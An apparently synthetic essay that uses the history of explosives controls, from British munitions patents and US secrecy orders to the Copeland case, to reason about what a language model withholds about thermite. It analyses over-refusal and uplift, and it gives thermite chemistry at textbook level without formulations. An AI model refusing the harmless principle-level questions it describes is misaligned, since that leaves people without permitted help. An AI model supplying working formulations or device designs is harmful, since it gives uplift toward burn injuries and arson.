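# Controls on explosives and pyrotechnic chemistry as a guide to what language models should withhold about thermite

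## Thermite and the kinds of knowledge about it

Thermite is a mixture of a powdered metal and a metal oxide that produces great heat and molten metal when ignited. The best-known version uses aluminium and iron oxide. Railway crews use it to weld track, and armies have filled incendiary bombs with it. Chemists class it, along with explosives and propellants, as an energetic material, meaning a substance or mixture that releases stored chemical energy quickly.

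For more than 150 years governments have tried to control the dangerous part of that class while leaving ordinary chemistry open. They have used patents and secrecy orders, licences, limits on published instructions, rules about ingredients, and transport classifications. Developers of language models now face a similar problem. When a user asks about thermite, the model has to explain, decline, or do some of each. Whether the old controls can guide that choice depends first on what there is to know about thermite and who needs which part of it.

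### The reaction

The textbook equation for aluminium and iron oxide is short:

Fe₂O₃ + 2 Al → 2 Fe + Al₂O₃

Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly than iron does, so in the reaction the oxygen passes from the iron to the aluminium, and the difference in energy comes out as heat.

Students work out how much heat from standard enthalpies of formation. The enthalpy of formation of a compound is the heat change when one mole of it forms from its elements, with a minus sign when heat is given off; for a pure element in its normal state it is zero by convention. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Standard Thermodynamic Properties for Selected Substances*, a table in a free online textbook, has −1,676 kilojoules per mole for aluminium oxide and −824.2 for iron(III) oxide. The heat of reaction is the total for the products minus the total for the starting materials:

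ΔH = [−1,676 + 2 × 0] − [−824.2 + 2 × 0] = −851.8 kJ

Chemistry LibreTexts' *Thermite Reaction*, an entry on the reaction as a lecture demonstration, gives the heat released as 851.5 kJ, a negligible difference from 852 kJ. The entry also notes that entropy works against the reaction, because the products are slightly more ordered than the reactants. This effect is small. The textbook table gives an entropy change of about −38 joules per kelvin, which at room temperature offsets only about 11 of the 852 kJ.

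The reaction releases nearly four times the heat needed to melt the iron. The University of Sydney's *CHEM1612 Worksheet 2* includes the calculation as a six-mark exam question from November 2009. Heating two moles of iron from 25 °C to its melting point takes 75.5 kJ, heating the aluminium oxide alongside it takes 119 kJ, and melting the iron takes 28 kJ, for a total of 222.5 kJ. The calculation treats heat capacities as constant when they actually vary with temperature, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion still holds.

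The surplus makes everything hotter. As the Royal Society of Chemistry explains in its notes for teachers, a barbecue needs oxygen from the air, whereas the iron oxide in thermite supplies its own. Shutting out the air therefore will not put the reaction out. The internal oxygen supply also allows a large enough reaction to heat up past the melting point of iron, 1,538 °C, to its boiling point, 2,861 °C. Goldschmidt's *Original Thermit*, a 2026 brochure from the company that traces its rail-welding business to the inventor Hans Goldschmidt's patents of the 1890s, gives a round figure of 3,000 °C.

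All of this concerns only how atoms and energy balance. A student can get full marks on the Sydney question without knowing how to make or handle a working mixture.

### Explosive, pyrotechnic, incendiary

People often call thermite an explosive, but whether it is one depends on what they mean by the word. An ordinary fire burns only as fast as fuel and air can meet. In a deflagration, the fuel and the source of oxygen are already mixed, and each hot layer ignites the next. The flame moves slower than sound, often at about a metre per second. A detonation has a shock wave at its front and moves faster than sound, at kilometres per second. TNT detonates, while black powder deflagrates but still produces enough gas to fire a musket ball.

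Thermite's reaction also spreads by its own heat, but its equation has no gas among the products. Nitroglycerine, which appears on the same Sydney worksheet, releases 1,420 kJ per mole, a figure of the same order as thermite's 852, but four moles of the liquid turn into 29 moles of gas. The blast comes from that gas and the speed at which it forms. Most thermites melt and burn what they touch rather than shatter it.

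Legal definitions of explosives can differ from the chemist's. *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the European Union's law on classifying and labelling chemicals, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, starts from the chemist's idea that an explosive substance can react chemically to produce gas at such a temperature, pressure and speed as to damage its surroundings. It then adds pyrotechnic substances "even when they do not evolve gases", and defines these as substances designed to produce heat, light, sound, gas or smoke through a reaction that sustains itself without detonating. So a chemist who says thermite does not explode and an official who classifies it as an explosive may both be correct. Whether that classification is correct for thermite made for welding has been in legal dispute since 2016.

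The regulation also covers articles, meaning finished products that contain an energetic material, but it excludes devices so small or so well enclosed that an accidental ignition would have no effect outside them. A powder that belongs to the class in a drum can therefore be excluded from it in a sealed device.

In the law of war, whether a weapon counts as incendiary depends on its purpose. The treaty text published by Overheid.nl (1987), the Dutch government's legal database, defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" through a chemical reaction in a substance delivered on the target. The definition excludes flares, tracers and smoke munitions, even if they start fires, and munitions that combine an incendiary effect with blast, penetration or fragments. It names no chemicals. UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons*, a page from the United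 Nations disarmament office, gives napalm and white phosphorus as examples and does not mention thermite. A thermite bomb built to burn a town would plainly qualify, but a crucible of thermite over a railway track would not.

### Who uses it

Thermite's civil uses are large and routine, which is part of the difficulty in deciding what to withhold. Goldschmidt says its product is used to weld 11,000 kilometres of track each year, and that it has sold 96 million portions since 1895, each a ready-made charge for one weld. These are a seller's figures, but nobody doubts that the trade is worldwide. To make a weld, the crew lines up two rail ends with a gap between them, clamps a heat-resistant mould around the gap and preheats it. The reaction takes place in a crucible above, and molten steel runs down into the mould and fuses with the rail ends. The crew later grinds the joint smooth.

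Thermite rail welding involves a good deal of teaching. *Requirements for the European Education of Railway Track Welders in Aluminothermic Welding*, by Tim Jessop and Hans van den Brug (2006), describes a plan for a common European welders' qualification, drawn up with some 50 rail-welding experts at workshops in five countries. The course would take 120 hours, with 40 on theory, including four on basic metallurgy, and 80 on practice. A welder would then need a year of supervised work for a certificate, and would have to renew it every two years. Regulators also publish on thermite welding. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Thermite Head-Defect Repair Welds at the Eastern Mega Site* (2019) reports on eight repair welds, from two competing suppliers, that researchers put into curves on a working main line in West Virginia.

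Electricians use a similar process, with copper oxide in place of iron oxide, to make permanent joints in earthing systems. ABB's *FurseWELD Exothermic Welding System*, a manufacturer's page, advertises more than 45 standard types of connection. Metallurgists also use aluminium to extract metals from their oxides. They seldom make iron this way because coke is cheaper, but they do make ferrovanadium and ferroniobium, two alloys that go into steel. The United States Geological Survey's *Chromium Statistics and Information* lists the aluminothermic process among the ways to make chromium metal, and according to the US National Academies, some of that metal has gone into aerospace superalloys.

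Experts disagree about using thermite in schools. The Royal Society of Chemistry calls the reaction one of the most impressive demonstrations of its kind that a learner is likely to see. British explosives rules now forbid many of the older methods to anyone without a certificate, and the society's *Thermite under a beaker* (2026) describes a much smaller version from CLEAPSS, a body that advises schools on science safety. *Chemistry Demonstrations That Should Not Be Done in the K–12 Instructional Space*, from the safety board of the American science teachers' association (NSTA), urges every school district to have thermite professionally removed and to prohibit further purchases. The board cites splattering molten iron, sparks that start secondary fires, and fragments of the vessel thrown out at high speed, as well as larger classes and new teachers without safety training.

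That disagreement is about who may hold and ignite thermite, not about its chemistry. Even the American paper, the stricter of the two, names both ingredients and explains what the reaction does, because teachers need to know this to follow its advice.

Militaries have used thermite in incendiary bombs and grenades, and soldiers use it to disable munitions and wreck equipment they do not want an enemy to have. Incendiaries are notorious for the burns they cause, which UNODA describes as severe, often fatal, and difficult to treat in survivors.

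### Five levels of detail

A rule about "thermite information" would cover both an exam question and instructions for a bomb. To compare rules that draw finer distinctions, this reference sorts questions into the five levels below by how close their answers come to a working means of harm. The levels are this reference's own and have no legal standing.

| Level of detail | What it covers | A harmless example question |
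|---|---|---|
| Principle | Why the reaction happens and how much heat it gives | Why does aluminium take oxygen from iron oxide? |
| Hazards and safety | What can go wrong and how to prevent injury | Why must a rail-welding mould be dry before the metal runs in? |
| Use of a finished commercial product | Work with a bought kit, as its maker intends | What should an inspector look for in a finished rail weld? |
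| Formulation | The exact make-up of a mixture | Why might a manufacturer keep the make-up of its welding portions secret? |
| Device or attack | The design of a weapon, or its use against people or property | Does the law of war treat a thermite bomb as an incendiary weapon? |

The last two questions are about formulations and weapons, but they are harmless because they can be answered without giving a formulation or a weapon design. A request for the formulation or design itself would use nearly the same words, so a censor or computer program that sorts requests by alarming words will misjudge one or the other.

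The knowledge needed for rail welding falls within the upper three levels. In the course that Jessop and van den Brug describe, trainees learn to select the correct portion, but the listed skills don't include mixing one. Goldschmidt's brochure explains the principle and the eight steps of a weld but omits the exact composition. A track welder would therefore lose very little under a rule that withheld only the formulation.

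Withholding formulations would hinder other people more. Metallurgists who develop alloys routinely work with formulations, and so do the chemists at the companies that make the portions. School demonstrations are also an awkward case. The British methods are safer because they fix the quantities, so a teacher who follows one is handling a formulation, however small. The order of the levels matches danger fairly well but is a poorer guide to who has a good reason to ask.

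### How a model comes to refuse, and how it errs

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including chemistry textbooks. At that stage it has no policy on thermite. Its developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers, from human raters or from other models that apply written rules. Answers with higher scores become more likely. This training can also make refusals more likely, and the model may then refuse requests that only superficially resemble those in the training examples. Many developers also run separate filters that scan the request or the draft reply and can block it.

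Unlike a licensing office, a language model can seldom confirm that a user is a welder, and it cannot inspect a storage site or check a reference. It has to rely mostly on the conversation.

A model can therefore err by giving harmful help or by refusing a request it should have answered, which is called over-refusal. The usual measure of harmful help is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what public sources already provide. Declining to balance the equation at the head of this section would be over-refusal, because the same equation appears in first-year exams.

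A model that is more cautious about thermite in general will help fewer people do harm but refuse more harmless questions, and a less cautious model does the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that one thermite question in a thousand comes from someone who means harm. If the questions are about principle, refusing them all turns away 999 people and hardly hinders the one. If they are about building a device, few of the 999 need the answer, and the one who means harm might kill someone if the device works. A model that can tell these levels of knowledge apart can reduce both errors.

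Uplift is harder to judge than its definition suggests, because a public fact can still be hard to use. The correct version may be in an old journal among many incorrect ones. A model that picked out the correct version, adapted it to the user's circumstances and corrected the user's mistakes would add a good deal, even if every sentence it wrote was already in print.

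## Patents, secrecy orders and export rules since 1859

A patent is a bargain between an inventor and the state. The inventor describes the invention fully enough for a skilled person to repeat it, and the state publishes the description and bars others from using the invention without permission for some years. Acosta Díaz and Kiri, in *Tacit Knowledge and Secrecy in the Patent Office* (2026), see patents as a bridge between industrial secrecy and the sharing of knowledge that benefits society. The drawback for weapons is that the state rewards people for publishing instructions it does not want its enemies to have.

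### Britain's munitions patents

Britain ran into this drawback during the Crimean War of the 1850s. The government blocked publication of a patent application for incendiary materials until after the peace treaty, according to *The Secret Life of Patents*, an article from the intellectual property firm Kangxin.

In March 1859 the Attorney General asked the House of Commons for a standing power to keep munitions inventions secret. In a speech preserved in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he complained that a patented invention soon became public at home and then abroad, because the Patent Office corresponded with foreign governments and societies. His bill would vest munitions inventions in the Crown and let officials seal the papers for as long as they thought advisable. He expected no constitutional objection, since in ancient times the Crown had claimed an exclusive right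 to all military inventions.

Parliament passed the bill in 1859. The *Patents and Designs Act 1907* still allowed the inventor of an improvement in "instruments or munitions of war" to assign it to the War Secretary or the Admiralty, and made a promise of secrecy binding even if the inventor received nothing in return. *Inventions and official secrecy* (O'Dell, 1994), a history of British secret patents, continues from the 1859 Act to the origins of the Official Secrets Act, which Parliament first passed in 1889.

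The scheme relied on inventors being willing to deal with the War Office, and it covered only inventions that somebody already recognised as military. It would miss an invention made for a peaceful purpose that later turned out to have military uses.

### Goldschmidt's open patent

In March 1895 the German chemist Hans Goldschmidt applied for a German patent on the thermite process, as a way of producing metals and alloys. He wanted very pure metals, and ordinary smelting leaves some carbon in the product. In his American patent, he conceded that chemists already knew the reaction well and had made metals and alloys with it, and claimed a practical way of carrying it out.

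Hans Goldschmidt openly published his thermite process. In 1898 he published a long paper on it in a leading German chemistry journal, and he and Claude Vautin described it in English in the *Journal of the Society of Chemical Industry*. By then he had seen that the heat and the molten metal were useful for welding. Tramway engineers in Essen, where his company was based, had their first thermite-welded track in 1899, and the worldwide rail-welding trade grew from there.

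German patents then lasted fifteen years, so this one had expired by 1910. In 1915 German airships dropped thermite-filled incendiary bombs on British towns, and in the Second World War air forces on both sides used far more thermite incendiaries.

It is hard to see how a patent official in 1895 could have prevented the later use of thermite in bombs. The application concerned metallurgy. Even an examiner who foresaw the weapon would have had to weigh that future risk against the benefits of an industry about to emerge, and sealing the papers would not have removed the reaction from the chemical literature. There is also no sign that the bomb makers depended on the patent. They had the journals, a domestic manufacturer and their own chemists, and a bomb requires a good deal of engineering that a process for making metals does not cover.

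### The American secrecy order

The United States made secrecy compulsory through secrecy orders, which Congress authorised during the First World War and again in 1940. The patent office imposed them on more than 11,000 applications during the Second World War. It lifted 6,575 of them after 1945, but by 1951 nearly 2,400 applications were under orders again, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia entry. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. It covers inventions that a private person or company developed and owns without government support, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, a page maintained by the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood, calls remarkable.

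Patent office staff screen new applications for subjects that the defence agencies have asked to see. They then let the Defense Department, the Energy Department (for nuclear matters) or another designated agency inspect the ones that might matter. A 1971 edition of the agencies' subject list and a redacted 2009 edition are public, but the government has not released the current criteria. The Federation of American Scientists noted of the 2018 figures that outsiders therefore cannot know the real scope of the system.

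The Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency concludes that publication would harm national security, according to the USPTO's paperwork notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The Commissioner cannot weigh the agency's opinion against the value of publishing.

Secrecy orders come in three types. The mildest is essentially an export control. The inventor may use the data widely and file in certain foreign countries, but may not disclose the data in a way that would amount to an unlawful export. A stricter type puts the application under the same rules as any other classified document. A general order covers cases that the other two do not fit, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department. Under all three, the patent office normally examines the application until it is ready for approval and then stops. It does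 not publish the application or grant the patent.

A secrecy order lasts one year. The agency can renew it any number of times, for a year each time, by giving notice that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders continue without annual renewal.

An order ends when the defence agency drops its objection to disclosure and the Commissioner rescinds the order. The inventor can petition for rescission, or for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, but USPTO forwards the petition to the agency for decision. An inventor whose petition is denied can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. USPTO expects only about five petitions for rescission a year, and about twenty to disclose or to modify an order. Inventors can also claim compensation. One couple who sued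 the Air Force settled in 2015 for $63,000. Once an order is rescinded, the patent can issue, sometimes decades late. The Federation's page lists six such patents from fiscal 2014 and three from 2015.

The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 5,915 at the end of fiscal 2020 to 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to patent office totals collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In fiscal 2024 the office imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. Only 103 of the new orders were the type for classified information, while 145 were the mild, export-control type.

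The latest count of secrecy orders is 6,543, for fiscal 2025. It comes from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article since updated by its publisher, which reports 102 new orders and 30 removals. The article is a weaker source than the patent office, but its figures are consistent with the earlier count of 6,471. *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about secrecy orders, gives the same total and adds that 18 of the year's orders applied to private inventors. On these figures, fewer than one order in 200 ended during the year, so orders that formally expire annually are close to permanent in practice.

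Some evidence suggests that this kind of secrecy works. Other inventors were slower to cite patents that had been under wartime secrecy orders, and new technical terms in those patents spread more slowly than terms from patents the office had published. Terms from secret chemical patents were also less likely to appear in chemical companies' product catalogues. The comparison is imperfect because officials did not choose inventions for secrecy at random, but it suggests that withholding a description before anyone has read it slows other people down. The drawback is that it slows civilian chemists as well as enemies. Some American lawyers also object that an order on a private inventor's own work forbids speech before it happens, which the First Amendment rarely permits.

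### What export law leaves free

Most technical knowledge never appears in a patent application. The United States controls some of it through export law, which can treat explaining something to a foreigner as an export, even when both people are in the United States.

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses and some less sensitive military items. The ITAR control "technical data", chiefly the information required to design, make, operate or repair a listed item, but also anything under an invention secrecy order. The EAR have a similar category called "technology". Both sets of rules exclude a great deal of information from these categories.

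| Kind of information | What the ITAR leave out | What the EAR leave out (mainly part 734) |
|---|---|---|
| Published material | Information generally available through bookshops, open subscriptions, public libraries or open conferences in the US | Anything available to the public without limits on passing it on, including on open websites |
| Patents | Patents available at any patent office | Patents and published applications, unless under a secrecy order |
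| Teaching | General scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities | Instruction in an academic institution's catalogue courses and teaching laboratories |
| General descriptions | Basic marketing information on function or purpose, and general system descriptions | System descriptions that are not proprietary |

The ITAR's teaching exemption covers general principles taught in schools, including the heat calculation for thermite. The exemption for published material depends only on where the information is available, not on its type or danger, so a formulation printed in a library book qualifies. Together, the two exemptions allow an American professor to lecture to foreign students on the aluminothermic process, or give them copies of Goldschmidt's patents, without asking anyone's permission.

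Officials have found the published-information exemption too broad in at least one case. Since 2020 the EAR have controlled certain computer files for making firearms, even after someone has posted them on the internet. The rule applies to files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver. A printed description of the same part remains exempt. The rule's drafters evidently thought that a file a machine can execute differs from a text a gunsmith has to interpret, even when both contain the same facts.

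The ITAR also require government approval for a "defense service", which includes helping a foreign person to design, produce or use a weapon on the list. This requirement expressly applies even if all the information the helper relies on is in the public domain. An engineer may therefore send published papers to a foreign army, but needs a licence to help its designers turn them into a munition.

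These rules apply to thermite only if the item in question is on a control list, and the lists do not cover every hot-burning powder. Category V of the US Munitions List covers explosives, propellants, incendiary agents and their constituents, including pyrotechnics formulated for particular military purposes and metal powders that meet set limits of composition, purity and grain size. The Commerce Department's list covers other pyrotechnics specially designed for military use. Some aluminium powder is subject to missile controls because solid rocket fuel contains it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export controls, has a similar munitions list that includes powders of "reactive materials" designed for the liners or casings of warheads.

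Regulators have combined two tests, one based on a product's measurable properties and one based on the purpose it was designed for. The property test is easy to apply at a border, but it can restrict a civilian powder or miss a military one. The purpose test reflects what people worry about. It treats a rail-welding charge as a civil product, for example, however hot the charge burns. But it requires officials to find out what the designer intended.

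### The nerve-agent patent of 1975

All these exemptions assume that publication is final. In January 1975 the British government tried to reverse it.

VX is a nerve agent and one of the most poisonous chemical weapons ever made. On 5 January 1975 the *Sunday Times* reported that a patent for it had been declassified and that anyone could read it. Copies were in several public libraries. Officials withdrew them within ten days, according to *A secret formula, a rogue patent and public knowledge about nerve gas* (Balmer, 2006), which draws on declassified papers. The Defence Department also removed the document from the Patent Office's files. A New Zealand newspaper reported this in its *Cabled Briefs* column on 13 January.

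The next day the government gave Parliament its account, recorded in Hansard's *Written Answers* (1975). It said Britain had "never patented VX". The 1962 application covered improvements in the processes for making a group of compounds that includes VX, and officials had kept it secret because of the possible military uses. By 1973, however, much about these agents was widely known, partly because governments had been disclosing information in the hope of a ban on chemical weapons. The Western countries concerned had agreed in 1971 to declassify the nature of VX itself. Officials saw no reason to keep the application secret and let it be published in February 1974. The government was now reviewing its declassification procedures and considering whether to make the information secret again. When another member asked why VX had come off the secret list, the minister, William Rodgers, had nothing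 to add.

The 1973 decision followed an argument that still sounds reasonable, that the document could be released because the facts in it were already public. The law encouraged that reasoning. Rodgers told Parliament that the test for releasing a secret application was whether publication would prejudice "the defence of the realm" (Hansard, 1975). By then the document probably contained little that was new to a hostile state. It might have been more useful to a small group of criminals, but the statutory wording directed officials' attention to enemies of the state. The Patents Act 1977 added a separate power to hold back information that might endanger "the safety of the public".

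Balmer shows that the government's position shifted several times before the minister spoke. Officials and others disagreed about how much unwritten skill a person would still need to make the agent, how much the document had really revealed, and the aims and abilities of the people who might misuse it. Someone who pictured a trained chemist with a laboratory had reason for alarm, while someone who pictured an amateur could conclude that nothing much had happened. Balmer focuses on how secrecy let these readings coexist in different places, but his account also shows that nobody could settle how dangerous the document was from its text alone.

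The withdrawal was at best a partial recall. The patent had been public for about eleven months, and removing library copies could not recover readers' notes, photocopies or sets sent abroad. A far larger audience also learned from the newspaper report and the withdrawal that the document existed and was worth finding. Still, only a handful of libraries held paper copies, and these were awkward to get at, so removing them did make the patent harder to obtain for anyone who had not already seen it. Nobody can measure what the withdrawal achieved, because there is no record of how many people had read the patent. The same operation would achieve less now, because a file on the internet can be copied thousands of times within a day.

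The problem came up again in October 1978, when *New Scientist* published an article about the availability of information that terrorists might use. Hansard (1978) records that the British Library restricted access to the material. The arts minister was responsible for the library and the Trade Secretary for the Patent Office. The Defence Secretary could speak only for his own department's holdings, which were about 570 patents in force and about 100 applications with orders against publication (Hansard, 1978). In 1984 a defence minister, asked to keep useful industrial and military literature out of libraries, replied that official secrets had legal protection but that controlling anything else was "neither feasible nor desirable in a free society" (Hansard, 1984).

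### The argument from prior publication

Goldschmidt's patents are about 130 years old and free to read. Many people conclude that repeating what an old patent contains cannot do harm. They reason that anyone who wants the information can already get it, so refusing to repeat it inconveniences honest readers and protects no one.

The argument has respectable support. The British officials held roughly this view in 1973, and the exemptions in export law rest on similar reasoning. The US Justice Department found in 1997 that bomb-making instructions were already easy to obtain. Fairness also supports the argument, because librarians hand over old patents without asking why people want them, and it would be odd to hold a person who reads one aloud to a stricter standard.

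The argument is weakest where it moves from "anyone can have it" to "anyone who wants it has it". Patent offices hold many millions of documents. The titles are often unhelpful, and older documents use obsolete chemical names and trade terms. Examiners check whether an invention is new and whether the description seems adequate, but they do not test it in a laboratory. American practice even allows examples that the inventor has never carried out, provided they are not worded as completed work. Somebody who wants a working result has to find the relevant documents, discard the poor ones and understand the rest.

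A patent can be harder to understand than it looks, because the law requires it to teach a person skilled in the field, and the writer can leave out whatever such a person would know. A newcomer may not notice the gaps that an experienced metallurgist would fill without thinking. Goldschmidt's company keeps the composition of its welding portions out of its brochure, so it presumably does not believe that its founding patents disclosed everything.

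A helper who finds and sorts the information and fills in the gaps therefore provides uplift, and some laws reflect this. The clearest precedent is the ITAR's rule on defence services, which leaves published papers unrestricted but requires a licence for the help. The firearms-file rule draws a narrower version of the same distinction.

In *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, Keller (2026) argues that the audience for published patents has changed, and describes patent filings as the world's largest database of open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence gathered from public material. This is an opinion piece, concerned more with national advantage than with crime. But if software can now search and connect filings that once sat unread, obscurity protects less than it did when the British emptied their library shelves. Any single language model then adds less, because other tools can do the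 same searching. However, it is also less reassuring that a document was available for decades without causing trouble, because few people could find it then.

The reply that a model finds, selects and explains published material can also be taken too far, since every textbook and good teacher does the same. If any addition to the public record counted against an answer, nobody could explain why aluminium takes oxygen from iron oxide. An addition should be judged by what it brings the reader closer to. Even an excellent explanation of principles, hazards or safety brings nobody much closer to a weapon, so the argument from prior publication is hardly needed to justify it. But when the subject is a formulation or device, the missing explanation may be most of what a reader needs to get a result from a document, and the age of the patent is a poor reason for supplying it.

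The same patent can prompt very different requests. A historian may ask what Goldschmidt claimed in 1895, how he could patent a reaction that chemists already knew, and when his rights ran out. A model can answer these questions fully without giving proportions or a procedure. Someone else may ask it to turn the patent's examples into working directions, filling in the gaps and correcting the errors, which would provide help that the patent does not contain.

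How much caution a small addition to someone's knowledge calls for also depends on the substance. Thermite can burn a building and kill the people in it, but a nerve agent can kill far more people. The officials who removed information on VX from libraries therefore had a stronger reason to try, even with poor odds of success, than anyone would have for removing Goldschmidt's work on thermite.

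## Licences for explosives and fireworks since 1875

Licensing law governs who may make explosives, how much they may keep and for what purpose. It applies to the materials themselves, whereas patent and export law deal with descriptions of things. A person can therefore own books on explosives without a licence, and needs one only to make or keep explosives.

### Britain's Acts of 1875 and 1883

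The Explosives Act 1875 required people who made gunpowder to work in a licensed or already lawful factory, and required most owners to keep it in approved places. The same rules applied to other explosives. But anyone could make a small quantity "for the purpose of chemical experiment and not for practical use or sale", and a householder could keep up to 30 pounds (nearly 14 kilograms) for private use. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020), which sets out this history, refers to a long tradition of people teaching themselves through private experiments, including with explosives.

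The 1875 definition covered substances made to produce "a pyrotechnic effect" as well as those made to explode, so it could include something that only burns. When a man made petrol bombs in the early 1980s to protect his property from rioters, both sides in court accepted that he had made explosive substances. A thermite bomb would presumably count too. In another case, published by the law reporter ICLR, the defence argued that the jury, not the judge, should decide whether some devices had a pyrotechnic effect.

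Parliament quickly passed the Explosive Substances Act 1883 amid fears of Irish nationalist terrorism. The older crimes required proof that the accused meant to hurt someone or damage something, which is hard to show when the police find a bomb before anyone has used it. Section 4 of the new Act therefore made it a crime to make or hold an explosive substance in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of an unlawful purpose. "Explosive substance" includes the materials and apparatus for making one. Once the suspicion is established, the accused has to prove a "lawful object" on the balance of probabilities. The maximum sentence is now life imprisonment.

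The 1875 Act was mainly a safety law with modest penalties, while the 1883 Act dealt with serious crime, and a person could break one without breaking the other. In a Northern Irish case of 1971, the Lord Chief Justice gave the example of a man who borrows a shotgun to shoot birds in his orchard. His purpose is lawful, but he holds the gun unlawfully because he lacks the required certificate.

The Explosives Regulations 2014 now cover most of what the 1875 Act covered. They still provide for hobbyists, who generally need a licence, and they exempt small-scale laboratory work. Licensing officials consider whether the applicant is a fit person and whether the premises are safe, and have no reason to ask what the applicant has read.

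### Curiosity as a lawful object

In April 2018 police searched a terraced house in Coventry where Chez Copeland, a young man with autism and no criminal record, lived with his mother. They found a small quantity of a sensitive high explosive that he had made in the garden shed. He had already set off, or tried to set off, other home-made explosives in the back garden six or seven times and filmed the results. He told the police that a film about bomb disposal had made him want to understand how explosives worked. The police also found manuals for making explosives, and prosecutors charged him under a terrorism statute with possessing information, as well as under the 1883 Act.

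Before the trial, the judge ruled that experiment and self-education could not be a lawful object, so the jury would not hear that defence. He was following *R v Riding* (2009), in which the Court of Appeal had said that "mere curiosity" could not justify making a lethal pipe bomb. The Court of Appeal upheld his ruling, but the UK Supreme Court reversed it by three votes to two in March 2020.

Lord Sales, for the majority, read "object" as an ordinary word for a purpose. Learning and experimenting are purposes, and they are lawful in themselves because in England people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Parliament had exempted small chemical experiments only eight years before it passed the 1883 Act. Lord Sales pointed out that section 4 applies to chemistry teachers and research laboratories too. If prosecutors charged a teacher, the teacher would give education as the purpose, perhaps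 without any exact plan for the material, and a jury ought to be able to consider that answer.

The majority said the defence would fail if the accused knew that the experiments would hurt other people or damage their property, or was reckless about the risk, because the purpose would then be partly unlawful.

Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Hamblen dissented. They would have required a use specific enough for a court to see that it could be lawful. In their view, it was not enough for people to say they kept an explosive for their education without saying what they would do with it, or that they wanted to experiment without saying why. Explosions in a back garden carry an obvious risk of injury, damage and nuisance, and Copeland had not said how he would avoid it. Lord Sales had relied on earlier cases that accepted self-defence as a lawful object. The dissenters replied that the law of self-defence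 already limits when and how a person may use a weapon, while "experiment" has no such limits.

The ruling did not acquit Copeland. It let him put his explanation to a jury.

That October, the Court of Appeal's *R v Flint & Anor* (2020) showed how little the ruling might help other amateurs. Anthony Holmes was serving five years for explosives he had made at home. The court upheld his convictions even though the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that he could not have had a lawful object without a licence. A neighbour had logged nine bangs in ten days, and Holmes had broken two windows at someone else's house. Simon Flint also lost his appeal. He had carried explosive substances in a camper van, and one of his home-made devices had gone off in a garage where he stored others. The court added that the defence does not cover experiments that endanger other people or their property or cause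 a public nuisance. It will therefore seldom protect an amateur working with high explosive in an ordinary street.

The judges in *Copeland* agreed that a lawful purpose matters but disagreed about how specifically a person has to state it. The majority could accept a general answer because it would later be tested at trial against the videos, the messages and the neighbours' evidence. Language models are given the same general answer, that the user is curious or wants to learn, but usually have nothing to test it against. This hardly matters when a user asks why thermite reacts, since the answer is safe to give to almost anyone. It does matter when a user asks for a formulation, so *Copeland* is a weaker precedent for helping with that request than it first appears.

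### The American scheme of 1970

The United States set up its present system in the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) now administers the system. According to the law's opening statement of purpose, reprinted in ATF's *Federal Explosives Law and Regulations* (2012), Congress wanted to reduce the danger from misuse and unsafe storage of explosives without placing undue burdens on mining, farming, industry or other lawful uses.

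Importers, manufacturers and dealers need a licence, and other people generally need a permit to receive or transport explosives. Nobody may knowingly supply explosives to certain people, including those under 21, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people convicted of a serious crime. Licence holders must keep records that include the buyer's name, date and place of birth, address and intended use. Anyone who discovers a theft from their stock must report it within 24 hours.

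American law defines an explosive as any substance or device whose "primary or common purpose" is to work by exploding. The test is what people in general use the product for, so dynamite bought by a farmer to clear tree stumps counts as an explosive and cleaning fluid bought by a burglar does not. Under Britain's 1883 Act, the purpose of the particular person matters instead.

ATF must also publish a list of explosive materials every year. *Commerce in Explosives; 2025 Annual List of Explosive Materials* (2025) runs from acetylides of heavy metals to *Xanthomonas* hydrophilic colloid explosive mixture. A mixture that contains a listed material counts as explosive too.

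A binary explosive comes as two separate components, usually a fuel and a source of oxygen, neither of which is normally an explosive by itself. According to ATF's *Binary Explosives*, the bureau does not generally regulate the sale of the components while they stay separate, even when they are sold together as a kit. Combining them counts as manufacturing an explosive, and a business needs a licence to do it. A person who combines them only for private use, such as target practice, does not need a federal licence to do so, but needs a federal licence or permit to transport the mixture, must follow the storage rules, and may be breaking state law.

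Applying the rules only once chemicals are mixed keeps ordinary ingredients on open sale and makes it clear when the rules begin. But mixing usually happens in private, when the seller can no longer track the chemicals. Some countries have since tried to address this by requiring licences for the ingredients themselves.

Weapons come under a separate category, the destructive device. ATF's *Illegal Explosives* includes in it explosive, incendiary and poison-gas bombs, grenades, rockets and mines, and gives the petrol bomb as an example. Petrol is sold at every filling station and is not on the list of explosive materials, but a weapon made from it is still a destructive device. A thermite grenade is therefore a destructive device too, however ATF classifies its filling. The statutory definition excludes devices that nobody designed or adapted as weapons, such as a rail-welding kit.

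### Thermite's place in the American list

ATF's *2026 Annual List of Explosive Materials* repeats the 2025 list unchanged. Neither list names thermite, but both include "pyrotechnic compositions", which ATF's regulations define as mixtures that burn "without explosion" to produce brilliant displays, bright lights or sounds. Thermite gives off a bright light, but track welders use it to produce molten steel.

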